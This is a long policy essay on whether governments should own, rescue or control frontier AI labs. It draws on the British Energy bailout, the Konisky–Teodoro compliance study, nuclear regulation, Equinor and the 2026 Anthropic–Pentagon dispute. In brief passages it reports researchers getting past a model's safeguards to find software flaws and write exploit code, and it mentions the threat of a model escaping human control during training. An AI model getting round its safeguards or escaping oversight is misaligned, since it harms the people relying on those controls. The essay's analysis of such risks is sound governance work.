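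Patricia Hewitt, the trade and industry secretary, told Parliament in November 2002 that British Energy had reported a £41 million loss on its British business that May but still paid its shareholders a £48 million dividend (Hansard 2002). By the end of August the company had only £78 million in cash. The dividend illustrates how owners of a distressed company may also take money out while they still can, leaving less to pay for safety.

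British Energy asked for help on September 5, and four days later the government offered to lend it up to £410 million. The limit soon rose to £650 million. *The restructuring of British Energy* (2006), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examines the decision. The government normally let failing companies close, but in this case it feared power cuts. It also knew that a reactor needs cooling and supervision for as long as it contains fuel. Some reactors would have had to stay fueled for many years after they shut down, because there was too little capacity elsewhere to store or process the fuel.

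Nuclear inspectors had already warned that they might struggle to regulate the company if it went into administration, a British form of insolvency in which an outside administrator takes charge. The administrator would owe a duty to creditors but would have no overriding duty to protect health and safety. The inspectors could order improvements, but the company might have no money to make them. The inspectors also feared that skilled staff would leave.

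The government's advisers estimated that a rescue would cost taxpayers between £1.4 billion and £2.5 billion, and an administration between £1.2 billion and £2.5 billion. Officials chose the rescue because they thought its other risks were smaller.

The shareholders lost 87% of their investment, and the company's main creditors exchanged their claims for new bonds and 97.5% of the shares. On those terms, the owners of the $300 billion lab in the earlier example would expect to lose about $13 billion by releasing early, so they would still wait. The rescue kept the reactors staffed and supervised without giving future owners much reason to expect a bailout to protect their investment.

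The rescue was less successful at making British Energy careful about future costs. The government took over most of the cost of used fuel and dismantling, so the company had little incentive to keep that cost down. To counter this, the rescue agreement included rules on how the company ran its plants and allowed the government to pay it for reducing the bill. A year later the government had made none of these payments, and the agency enforcing the rules had one full-time official working on the company.

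The government was also slow to act. The National Audit Office's *Risk management the nuclear liabilities of British Energy plc* found that officials had decided not to intervene unless the company was in "publicly evident distress". Before September 2002, they had no right to see the company's internal financial information. A government that followed the same rule with an AI lab could miss the months when the lab's owners were most tempted to gamble.

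Hewitt told Parliament that the nuclear costs would fall to the state if British Energy failed, and that "no responsible Government could" walk away from them. NS Energy's *British government may have to subsidise nuclear power plants* (2010) reports that the state still had to cover any shortfall in the cost of dismantling the plants after the French company EDF bought British Energy, and that officials had not formally assessed whether EDF might run the plants in a way that brought that cost forward.

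A failing lab could also lose its safety staff and come under the control of someone who worked for its creditors. But a lab can turn off a model in minutes, and the model then needs no cooling, unlike a reactor that has been shut down. The main job would be guarding the weights, which takes far less money than keeping the whole company running. Safety is therefore a weaker reason to rescue a lab than it was to rescue British Energy. A law could fix the inspectors' problem more cheaply in advance by keeping a lab's safety duties in force during bankruptcy and setting money aside to pay for them.

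### Frontier labs under commercial pressure

No frontier lab has yet come close to failing, so there is no direct evidence of how one would behave. A 2026 decision by Anthropic shows how a healthy lab responded to commercial pressure. In February, it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards were inadequate. Its revenue was growing very quickly, so competition explains the decision better than financial distress does. A lab that pauses alone loses more revenue when other labs are ready to take its customers, as in the last row of the table.

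OpenAI made a more cautious choice in September, when it shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before the planned release. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The delay came at an awkward time, because OpenAI was trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. But the company was worth more than $1 trillion, so it had a lot to lose from a serious accident, and it had enough cash to wait. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A lab that needed the release to pay its next computing bill would have found the decision much harder.

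Distress could also reduce some risks. A lab that cannot pay for computing cannot train a much larger model, and a slump across the industry would slow all labs down. The danger is probably greatest just before that point, when a lab has already trained a powerful model and is running out of money to test and secure it. A rescue that paid for testing and security but not for the next training run would address that danger without speeding up the race between labs.

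## When the government is both owner and regulator

A regulator sometimes has to delay an AI model or take one off the market, and the lab's owners lose money when it does. If the government owned part of the lab, it would lose money too. Officials might then let the lab release a dangerous model early to avoid that loss, as private owners might.

In principle, owning a stake in a lab should not affect whether the government orders a delay. If a delay would cut the lab's value by $85 billion and prevent $100 billion of expected harm, it is worth ordering whoever owns the shares. But officials who managed a public stake would see their part of the $85 billion loss in the share price that week. The $100 billion is an estimate of damage from an accident that may never happen, or may happen under a different president.

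Officials with no stake can make the opposite mistake. They might order the same delay to prevent only $1 billion of harm, because the $85 billion would be other people's money. A public stake would give them a reason to take that money into account, so it could improve an overcautious regulator's decisions but worsen a lax one's.

### How much a public owner would lose

*The Shareholder's Brake*, from the newsletter scenarica, describes a hypothetical six-month delay that cuts OpenAI's value by 10%. The table applies that fall to three possible public stakes, using the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI set in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The table also assumes the government spends about $7 trillion a year and a public fund pays out 5% of its value annually.

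| Public stake | Loss from a 10% fall | Time the government takes to spend that much | Cut in the yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $4.3 billion | About 5 hours | About 60 cents |
| 50% of OpenAI | $43 billion | About 2 days | About $6 |
| Half of every large AI company, worth $7 trillion | $700 billion | About 5 weeks | About $100 |

The loss on a 5% stake is too small to matter to the federal budget, even at OpenAI's more recent valuation of $1.25 trillion. A short delay would also cost much less than 10%. OpenAI took in about $110 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so two weeks without sales would cost it about $1.5 billion, and a 5% owner's share of that would be $76 million. The company's value would fall by tens of billions only if investors concluded that its later models would face long delays too, or that a competitor would overtake it.

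If the government owned the same fraction of every large lab, delaying one model would cost it even less, but a rule that slowed the whole industry would cost it much more. The government would also have a reason to dislike new competitors in which it held no shares.

The corporate profits tax already gives the government a financial interest in the labs' success. A 5% stake would raise its total claim on a lab's profits from 21% to about 25%, and a 50% stake would raise it to about 60%. scenarica argues that a government that taxes a lab can still restrict it, whereas one that owns shares gradually stops wanting to. That is a weak argument against a 5% stake, which would be worth far less to the government than the tax it already collects. It is a better argument against appointing someone to manage the stake, because a fund manager would have a duty to object when a delay lowered the fund's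 value, while no official has to defend the tax revenue expected from OpenAI in 2035.

In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) worry that a regulator would hesitate to enforce rules against a company the government had invested in. They add that an agency buying AI might favor that company over its competitors, and that a president could present political pressure on the company as protecting the public's investment.

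Dividends would create a separate, political incentive to protect the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. When Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half in 2016 to help close a budget gap, he became deeply unpopular. He abandoned his campaign for reelection in 2018, and the winner had promised much larger payments. Walker had other political problems, but Alaska's politicians have treated the dividend as politically risky to cut ever since.

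Voters could easily see who had cut the Alaskan dividend, but they would find it much harder to connect a smaller AI payment with a particular delayed model. A loss of 60 cents would also be too small to campaign over, whereas a loss of $100 a person, or $400 for a family of four, is large enough for a lab's lobbyists to put in an advertisement. Under a plan like Senator Sanders's, the political incentive would therefore be strongest against broad safety rules.

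### The June 2026 withdrawal and the GPT-5.6 delay

The US government restricted new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, when it owned shares in neither company.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On June 12, the Commerce Department used national security export controls to bar foreigners from using either model, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 that Friday afternoon and covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for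 everyone.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, and found they could do the same. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests.

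The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. At first, Mythos 5 came back only for a set of American organizations.

If Anthropic's account is right, the order was an overreaction, and officials might have asked for better evidence before signing it if the government had owned a stake in the company. If the danger was serious, waiting for that evidence would have left the model on sale for longer. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stake would have led to a better decision or a worse one. Amazon's conduct is somewhat reassuring, because it owns a large stake in Anthropic and still reported a flaw that led to an expensive shutdown. But Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud business, so it had its own reputation to protect.

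OpenAI's restriction was milder. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners (Quartz, 2026), whose names it had given to the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that the government had requested this limited release and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates frontier models, tested the model while OpenAI's engineers answered questions in Washington. The public got the model on July 9, after the administration approved its release.

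Sam Altman told CNBC that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both took part in the approval. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman is also understood to have talked with both men about giving the government a stake in OpenAI. Those talks were still going on when the model came out.

There is no evidence that the offer affected the approval, and the two weeks of testing suggest that officials took the review seriously. But Axios pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about OpenAI's releases. That conflict can begin before the government receives any shares, because an official who hopes to announce a $42.6 billion gift has a reason to keep the company happy.

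The administration had already tied public income to a security decision in 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. If those chips would strengthen China's military, the payment does not reduce the danger. Otherwise, the companies should have received their licenses for free.

### How public bodies behave when someone else regulates them

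American environmental law applies to public and private organizations that do the same work, so researchers can compare them. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under air pollution rules from 2000 to 2011. They also studied 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013. They adjusted for differences including state, year, past violations and local incomes.

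Public power plants and hospitals were 9% more likely than private ones to break air pollution rules in a given year, and 20% more likely to be serious violators. Each gap was only about one percentage point, because most plants and hospitals followed the rules. Public water utilities had 14% more health violations than private ones and 29% more monitoring violations, such as testing too seldom or reporting a problem late. Monitoring violations are probably the better guide to the effect of ownership, because they depend on management rather than on how clean the local river is.

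When a power plant or hospital broke the rules, regulators were about 20% less likely to fine it if it was government-owned. Government-owned violators were also slightly less likely to face other penalties, but those differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by the incentives that each side faces. A private utility can usually pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise the money. When a regulator fines a public utility, the people it is trying to protect pay the fine, and no regulator can close a town's only water supply. Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost in court when its Tellico Dam threatened an endangered fish, and then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam from the law.

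These results apply more to a fully public lab than to one with a small public stake. A fully public lab would need money from Congress for its safety testing, and taxpayers would pay its fines. At a lab with a 5% public stake, private investors would still pay nearly all of any fine, so a regulator could punish the lab much as it does now.

The difference between public and private owners was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included every type of large polluter. Most of the public owners were local governments, which have less influence in Washington than a federal AI lab would, so the study may understate the problem for such a lab. Konisky said privatization was "not the only solution", according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Governments could also give public bodies stronger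 incentives and more help to follow the rules.

*Regulating Government*, an earlier review by Davies and Probst, found that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act, partly because local governments run most sewage plants. The review described the Energy Department's nuclear sites as the worst hazardous waste problems in the country.

### Nuclear weapons plants and nuclear power

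The US government owned the sites that made plutonium and other materials for its nuclear weapons, hired contractors to run them and set most of their safety rules itself. The sites did not need the licenses that civilian reactors did. For most of the Cold War, the government put production ahead of safety, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. In 1988 the public first learned of about 30 serious reactor incidents over three decades at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina.

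Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to inspect the Energy Department's nuclear weapons plants. It can investigate and make recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer publicly, but it cannot fine anyone or shut a plant down. In 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made plutonium parts for bombs. The contractor, Rockwell, later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million. The Energy Department expects the remaining cleanup of its old sites to cost more than $500 billion.

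The weapons plants are the clearest American example of what can go wrong when an owner regulates itself. But ownership was only part of the problem, because the plants also had no customers or outside researchers looking for faults. A publicly owned lab that sold its models openly would have both, while one that worked mainly on secret military projects would be much more like the weapons plants.

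The Atomic Energy Commission had a related conflict because it both regulated and promoted private nuclear reactors. Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, describes how public hearings in the early 1970s damaged the commission's reputation. Activists accused it of hiding its engineers' doubts about the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown. In 1974 Congress assigned the development of nuclear power to one new agency and safety to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Rothwell, 1992).

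Benson tested whether tougher reviews made reactors safer. Reactors licensed to operate before an important 1971 court ruling had waited 21 months on average for their licenses, while those under review at the time of the ruling waited 46 months. Among otherwise similar reactors, a 10% longer review was associated with about 4% fewer reported safety incidents once the reactor was running. Benson does not claim to have proved that the longer reviews caused the improvement.

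Scrutiny of the nuclear industry had begun to rise around 1970, so the 1974 breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission cannot explain all of any improvement that followed. A 1971 court ruling forced the commission to study environmental damage for itself, and its new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the industry that year not to expect the commission to fight its battles. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional attitude had survived at the new regulator.

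A later change of ownership points to the value of a strong regulator. From the late 1990s, about half of American nuclear reactors passed from utilities with state-controlled prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices. Most of the sellers were already private, though people often call this privatization. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that were not, which removes the effect of nationwide trends. Safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

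The sold reactors had fewer fires and fewer sudden power changes caused by malfunctions, and they exposed workers to less radiation, although the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare. Hausman thinks the new owners were more careful because they lost a lot of money whenever a reactor was shut. This incentive works only if a regulator can shut an unsafe reactor, and it may not work for a plant about to close anyway.

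The size of the improvement is disputed. A reanalysis of emergency shutdowns found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant in data from before 2008. Hausman (2019) replied. At least, the sales do not seem to have made the reactors more dangerous. A private lab could respond to a strong regulator in the same way if it had profits to lose.

### Keeping the owner and the regulator apart

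Norway is the standard example of a government that owns a company and regulates it well. In 1972 its parliament set up a state oil company, now called Equinor, and a separate directorate to supervise the oil industry, while a ministry made policy and awarded licenses. Norway later created a separate safety agency. The state still owns 67% of Equinor. The trade ministry manages the shares, and the energy ministry is responsible for oil policy.

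The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, makes similar recommendations in its non-binding guidelines on state-owned enterprises. A government should separate its roles as owner and regulator, put its shares under one professional body and hold state companies to the same laws as private ones. Norway also had a capable civil service and several foreign oil companies, whose practices the regulator could compare with the state company's.

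Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, applies the idea to AI labs. A separate public fund would hold the shares, and no ministry that regulates or buys AI could manage them. The fund would have few or no votes, and any directors it appointed would be independent and have a purely financial role. The lab would get no protection from safety rules, competition law or lawsuits, and no promise of a rescue.

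This would remove much of the danger of a small stake. It would help less under Sanders's plan, which is meant to give the public power over the labs, because officials cannot use half the votes to change what a lab does and also stay out of its decisions.

The United States would have to change its arrangements to follow such a plan. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, issues export controls and contains CAISI, so the same secretary oversees an investment portfolio and the testing of frontier models. If the department also held shares in OpenAI, Lutnick or a successor could lose public money by acting on the findings of the department's own evaluators.

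A regulator's independence is also hard to protect when it is unclear who the regulator is. Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release, and NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that its text disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing". But the administration blocked or delayed two companies' models within the month. It reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but did not publish them, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that it is still unclear who has the authority to decide whether a model is ready for release.

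If the standard for delaying a model is secret, the public cannot tell whether officials have relaxed it to protect an investment. Anthropic said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts. Publishing the standard would help in any case, but it would matter more if the government owned shares in a lab, because outsiders could check whether that lab had to meet the same standard as the others.

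A formal separation can still fail if the president or Congress wants the regulator to give way. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its five commissioners. In October the administration agreed to support at least $80 billion of reactors from Westinghouse in return for a possible share of the company's profits. Those reactors need licenses from the commission. It may well judge them fairly, but its members know that the president, who can fire them, wants the reactors built and that the Treasury may profit.

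Even when the regulator is separate from the government-owned business, Congress can override it, as it did with the Tellico Dam. The agency protecting endangered species was independent of the Tennessee Valley Authority, and its position prevailed in the Supreme Court, but lawmakers who wanted the dam changed the law. They would be similarly tempted if a regulator kept a government-owned lab from releasing its most profitable model.

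### Whether shares would help the government see inside a lab

The best argument for combining the two roles is that an owner can learn things a lab would hide from a regulator. Directors see a company's plans before it carries them out, so a government with a seat on the board might hear about a worrying test result months before a release, even if its regulators had not known to ask.

A passive stake like the one in Intel gives the government no such access. Even a director depends on what managers choose to report, and normally owes the company a duty that limits what they can tell a government agency. Sanders's bill would let public directors put safety ahead of profit, but they would still need their own technical staff to check the managers' claims.

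The government has obtained substantial access without owning anything. After the June order, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, and to assign its own engineers to help with the testing. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and to provide computing power for government research. An evaluator would learn far more about a model's dangers from this access than from board papers. But the promises are voluntary, and Anthropic could withdraw them. A law could make them compulsory for every frontier lab, including those in which the government held no shares.

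Full ownership would give the government the most access, since it could order its own employees to hand over anything. But fewer people would have a reason to make embarrassing findings public, as the history of the weapons plants suggests.

General Motors is a more ordinary example of how little an owner may learn. In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last shares in the company, GM began recalling cars with faulty ignition switches that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. The company eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths, and some of its engineers had known about problems with the switch for about a decade. The federal car safety agency considered a formal investigation of the airbag failures in 2007, when GM was fully private, and again in 2010, when the Treasury was its main owner, but decided against it both times. Public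 ownership probably did not cause the agency to miss the fault, but it did not help the government find it either.

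## How government control could change the risks of frontier AI

A government that controlled a frontier lab could decide which models the lab trained, who used them and how well they were protected. This control could make frontier AI safer, because a state lab might face less pressure to race domestic competitors and could get security help from intelligence agencies. But a president could also order the lab to build tools for surveillance or war, and few outsiders would know.

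### Control without ownership

A government can control a lab without owning it. The AI governance researchers who introduced the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 predicted that the US government would gradually increase its control over labs. It might put inspectors inside them, require approval for large training runs, restrict who could buy the models, or demand board seats. The researchers thought a full takeover was unlikely because such measures would give the government most of what it wanted.

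The Cairo Review argues that the power to decide when a model is released matters more than ownership. It expects US government control of the labs to grow in three stages. Officials would first learn more about the labs through tests and reports, then attach conditions to releases, and finally make the labs part of military and intelligence work. They would consider a formal takeover only if these steps failed or a crisis came. The June 2026 withdrawal of two Anthropic models supports the argument, since the government owned no shares in the company.

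But a model can be dangerous before its release. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a thief could steal the weights of a model that a lab uses only internally, and that a model could escape human control during training. The power to block a release would prevent neither. An owner could stop a training run or order better security, but so could a regulator whose powers began early enough in a model's development.

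### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most serious conflict so far between a lab and the US government was over military use. Anthropic's 2025 contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a person's approval. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that, within 180 days, all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

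On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei and threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to agree, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Three days later he instead punished Anthropic by declaring it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts because its products might expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

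Hegseth went further and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are contractors, and Anthropic runs its models in their data centers. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, compared the policy to the beginning of a "partial nationalization" of the industry and thought the policy made little sense. Within a week, the government had treated Claude as both essential and too dangerous to keep, while planning to continue using it for up to six months.

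Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin sided with the company in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it. She wrote that invoking national security was not "a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", as quoted in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). She also blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

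Anthropic lost in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). The court upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably worry that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge said the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

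On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation but not the other.

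### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I of the Defense Production Act, which is separate from the loan guarantees in Title III. Title I gives the president three powers:

- **Priority.** The government can require a company to fill its orders before anyone else's. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- **Compelled contracts.** The president can make a company accept an order it does not want.
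- **Allocation.** The president can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defense requires. The government rationed metals this way during the Korean War but has barely used the power since.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, says the government's case depends on whether it is asking for an existing product or a new one. If it wanted Claude without the two contract limits, it could argue that the model was the same and only the terms had changed. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of the product. Neither argument is certain to win, but Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power may favor the government.

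The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude without safety training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if courts treated model training as a form of expression. But a company that disobeyed an order could face criminal penalties, so it would probably comply and sue immediately. The threat alone might change a lab's behavior.

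The Defense Production Act would not let the president take over a lab. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A president might get a similar result by using the act to allocate computing power. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could reserve so many chips for its own project that private labs could no longer train frontier models. Courts might well block such a sweeping use of a law that does not mention AI.

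The Defense Production Act is due to expire within days. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends it to December 11, 2026, the same day the stopgap spending law described in GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* expires. Congress has renewed the act more than 50 times, so any lapse would probably be short. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reports that Trump said in September he could use the act against AI threats. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have used the act to help favored industries by stretching the meaning of national defense.

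### Military limits under a state owner

The Pentagon's supporters argue that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to voters. In the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer says a company cannot expect to be part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Thayer is right about who should decide, but Congress has not set the rules. Rozenshtein thinks the dispute would never have arisen if Congress had done so.

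If the government owned a lab, there would be no independent company to defend such limits. The lab's director could object, but a president who disagreed could probably replace the director, and the lab could hardly sue its owner. Its limits would most likely be government policies that the next defense secretary could rewrite.

Some private contracts may already work this way. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said its own Pentagon contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the published wording may allow any lawful use, with limits that depend on laws and policies the government can change.

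Private ownership is only a modest protection, since the military can go to another lab. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work before Hegseth made his threat. Anthropic's refusal probably did not prevent either use, but it started a public argument and brought the government before two courts. A state lab might have settled the same question in a classified memo. A law against the two uses would cover public and private labs, though violations would be harder to discover inside a secret public project.

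### Competition between American labs

Suppose the leading American lab is three months ahead of its closest domestic competitor and nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab. If the leading lab spent six months testing a new model, it would lose its lead at home. If the government merged all the American labs into one, the merged lab could spend those six months on testing and still be three months ahead of China.

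This benefit depends on the government controlling every American lab near the frontier. If it took over only one, that lab would face the same pressure as before. The benefit also depends on the government wanting to go slowly. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of thinking. A project with that aim could pool the labs' chips and go faster than any one lab alone.

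A merger would also reduce the variety of safety research. If five labs use different methods and one lab's method has a hidden flaw, the other four may notice the flaw or at least avoid it. A single project could preserve some of this variety by giving each approach its own team, as Hastings-Woodhouse recommends. But all the teams would have the same leaders, who might cut any team whose results were inconvenient.

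### Rivalry with China

A government takeover could lead China to speed up its AI development. If Chinese leaders saw an American national lab as a weapons program, they might give their own labs more chips and spy more on the American one. In the example above, a response that cut the American lead from nine months to four would leave too little time for six months of testing.

According to the Cairo Review, the United States and China already tend to mistake each other's oversight of AI for militarization. It reports that Chinese analysts see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington will not let a company's safety commitments limit national security. Foreign customers may also turn to Chinese models they can run themselves if they fear the US government will cut off access to American ones.

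State control could help if the United States and China wanted to slow AI development together. A president who ran the American project could promise a pause and carry it out, whereas a law or a regulator would be needed to hold five private labs to one. China would still want a way to verify the pause, and a secret government site might be harder to inspect than a commercial data center.

China has much more power over its companies than the United States does, yet it has not nationalized its leading labs. The Cairo Review calls its approach "state steering". Companies must register their models, and officials review their cybersecurity, influence who gets computing power and arrange partnerships with state-owned firms. The government is also a large customer. A lab can therefore serve national goals while remaining private.

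According to the Cairo Review, Beijing holds back from nationalizing its best labs because they need commercial customers, freedom to experiment and talented researchers, who might leave a nationalized lab. The government might go further in a war, after a serious accident or if an indispensable lab resisted its guidance. Even then, it would probably begin with stricter licenses and direct instructions. China's restraint is good evidence that a state with enough other powers gains little from owning a lab, but weaker evidence about whether government guidance makes labs safer.

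In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partners would start with a pilot project, expand it gradually, absorb other frontier projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Members would get access to advanced chips, which would give countries a reason to join. Belfield thinks the partnership could be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or by large technology companies.

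Sharing the project with allies would make it harder for one president to redirect it, but would also give spies more targets. China might find an alliance more threatening than a single country. Belfield expected frontier training to become too expensive for almost any company, but Anthropic's $81 billion listing suggests that private investors can still pay for it. The financial case for the partnership would therefore be much stronger after a crash.

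### Protecting the model weights

Government help is most valuable against foreign spies. The research organization RAND sorts labs' defenses into five levels. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third, which can probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The labs may have improved since then, but according to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND found that they might be unable to stop a determined foreign state without government help.

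If there were fewer labs, thieves would have fewer targets. Suppose five labs have similar models and each has an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The table shows how the chance of at least one theft changes under different policies.

| Policy | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| Leave all five labs as they are | 41% |
| Take over one lab and protect it perfectly | 34% |
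| Help all five labs halve their risk | 23% |
| Merge all five into a lab that attracts more spies and has a 30% risk | 30% |
| Merge all five into a lab with a 10% risk | 10% |

Taking over a single lab reduces the risk of theft only a little, because a thief can still steal from one of the other four. Giving every lab modest help with security reduces it more, and the government can do that without owning any of them. A well-protected merged lab has the lowest risk in the table, but a theft from it could do more harm if pooling the labs' chips had produced a more advanced model.

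A government takeover would probably reduce the danger of theft from a frontier AI lab, but would not remove it. The National Security Agency presumably had better defenses than most companies, yet hacking tools were stolen from it, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published them in 2016 and 2017. Other attackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a cyberattack that disrupted British hospitals.

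### Secrecy and warnings from inside

Secrecy helps protect model weights and dangerous discoveries, but it also keeps outsiders from finding mistakes. During the June 2026 withdrawal, Anthropic could test competitors' models and publicly dispute the government's reasons. Researchers at a classified lab could be prosecuted for doing the same.

Hastings-Woodhouse would partly replace outside scrutiny with better channels for raising concerns inside the project. Staff could raise safety concerns through a representative who kept their names secret, and the process would have to settle each dispute. Urgent warnings would go straight to senior leaders through a system modeled on CRITIC, which US intelligence began using in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

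A fast channel for warnings works only if the project's leaders want to hear them. If they had promised the president a new model by a certain date, they might ignore a researcher who asked for a delay. The researcher would then need someone to turn to outside the project, such as a congressional committee with security clearances and its own technical staff.

### Concentration of power

A leader who wants to rule illegally has always needed help from many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can leak an unlawful order. If AI systems did much of the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled those systems would need far fewer willing helpers. A government already commands the army and the police, so giving it sole control of the most capable AI would remove one of the remaining limits on its power.

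Private labs also concentrate power in executives whom voters can't remove. A government at least has elections, a legislature and courts, and Judge Lin's ruling against the president suggests those checks still work to some extent. This is the best argument for public control, but it depends on those institutions staying independent after the government controls the AI.

The most important factor is whether several independent groups have comparable AI. A government can restrict a private lab, and the lab can challenge the government in court. A single national lab would put the government and the lab under the same leader. In 2024 the research organization Forethought compared having one Western AGI project with having several. It was unsure whether a single project would reduce racing or improve security, but it expected one to concentrate power more, so it tentatively opposed a merger.

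### Safeguards for a national project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should centralize AGI development, but interviewed experts about how to make such a project safer. The result is a list of seven features:

1. **Reporting.** Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, with protected channels for emergencies and dissent.
2. **Pauses.** Staff or leaders can stop work in an emergency, and nobody can pass certain checkpoints without making a case that it is safe.
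3. **A board.** Technical experts have legal power from Congress to approve or block major decisions, such as training a new model.
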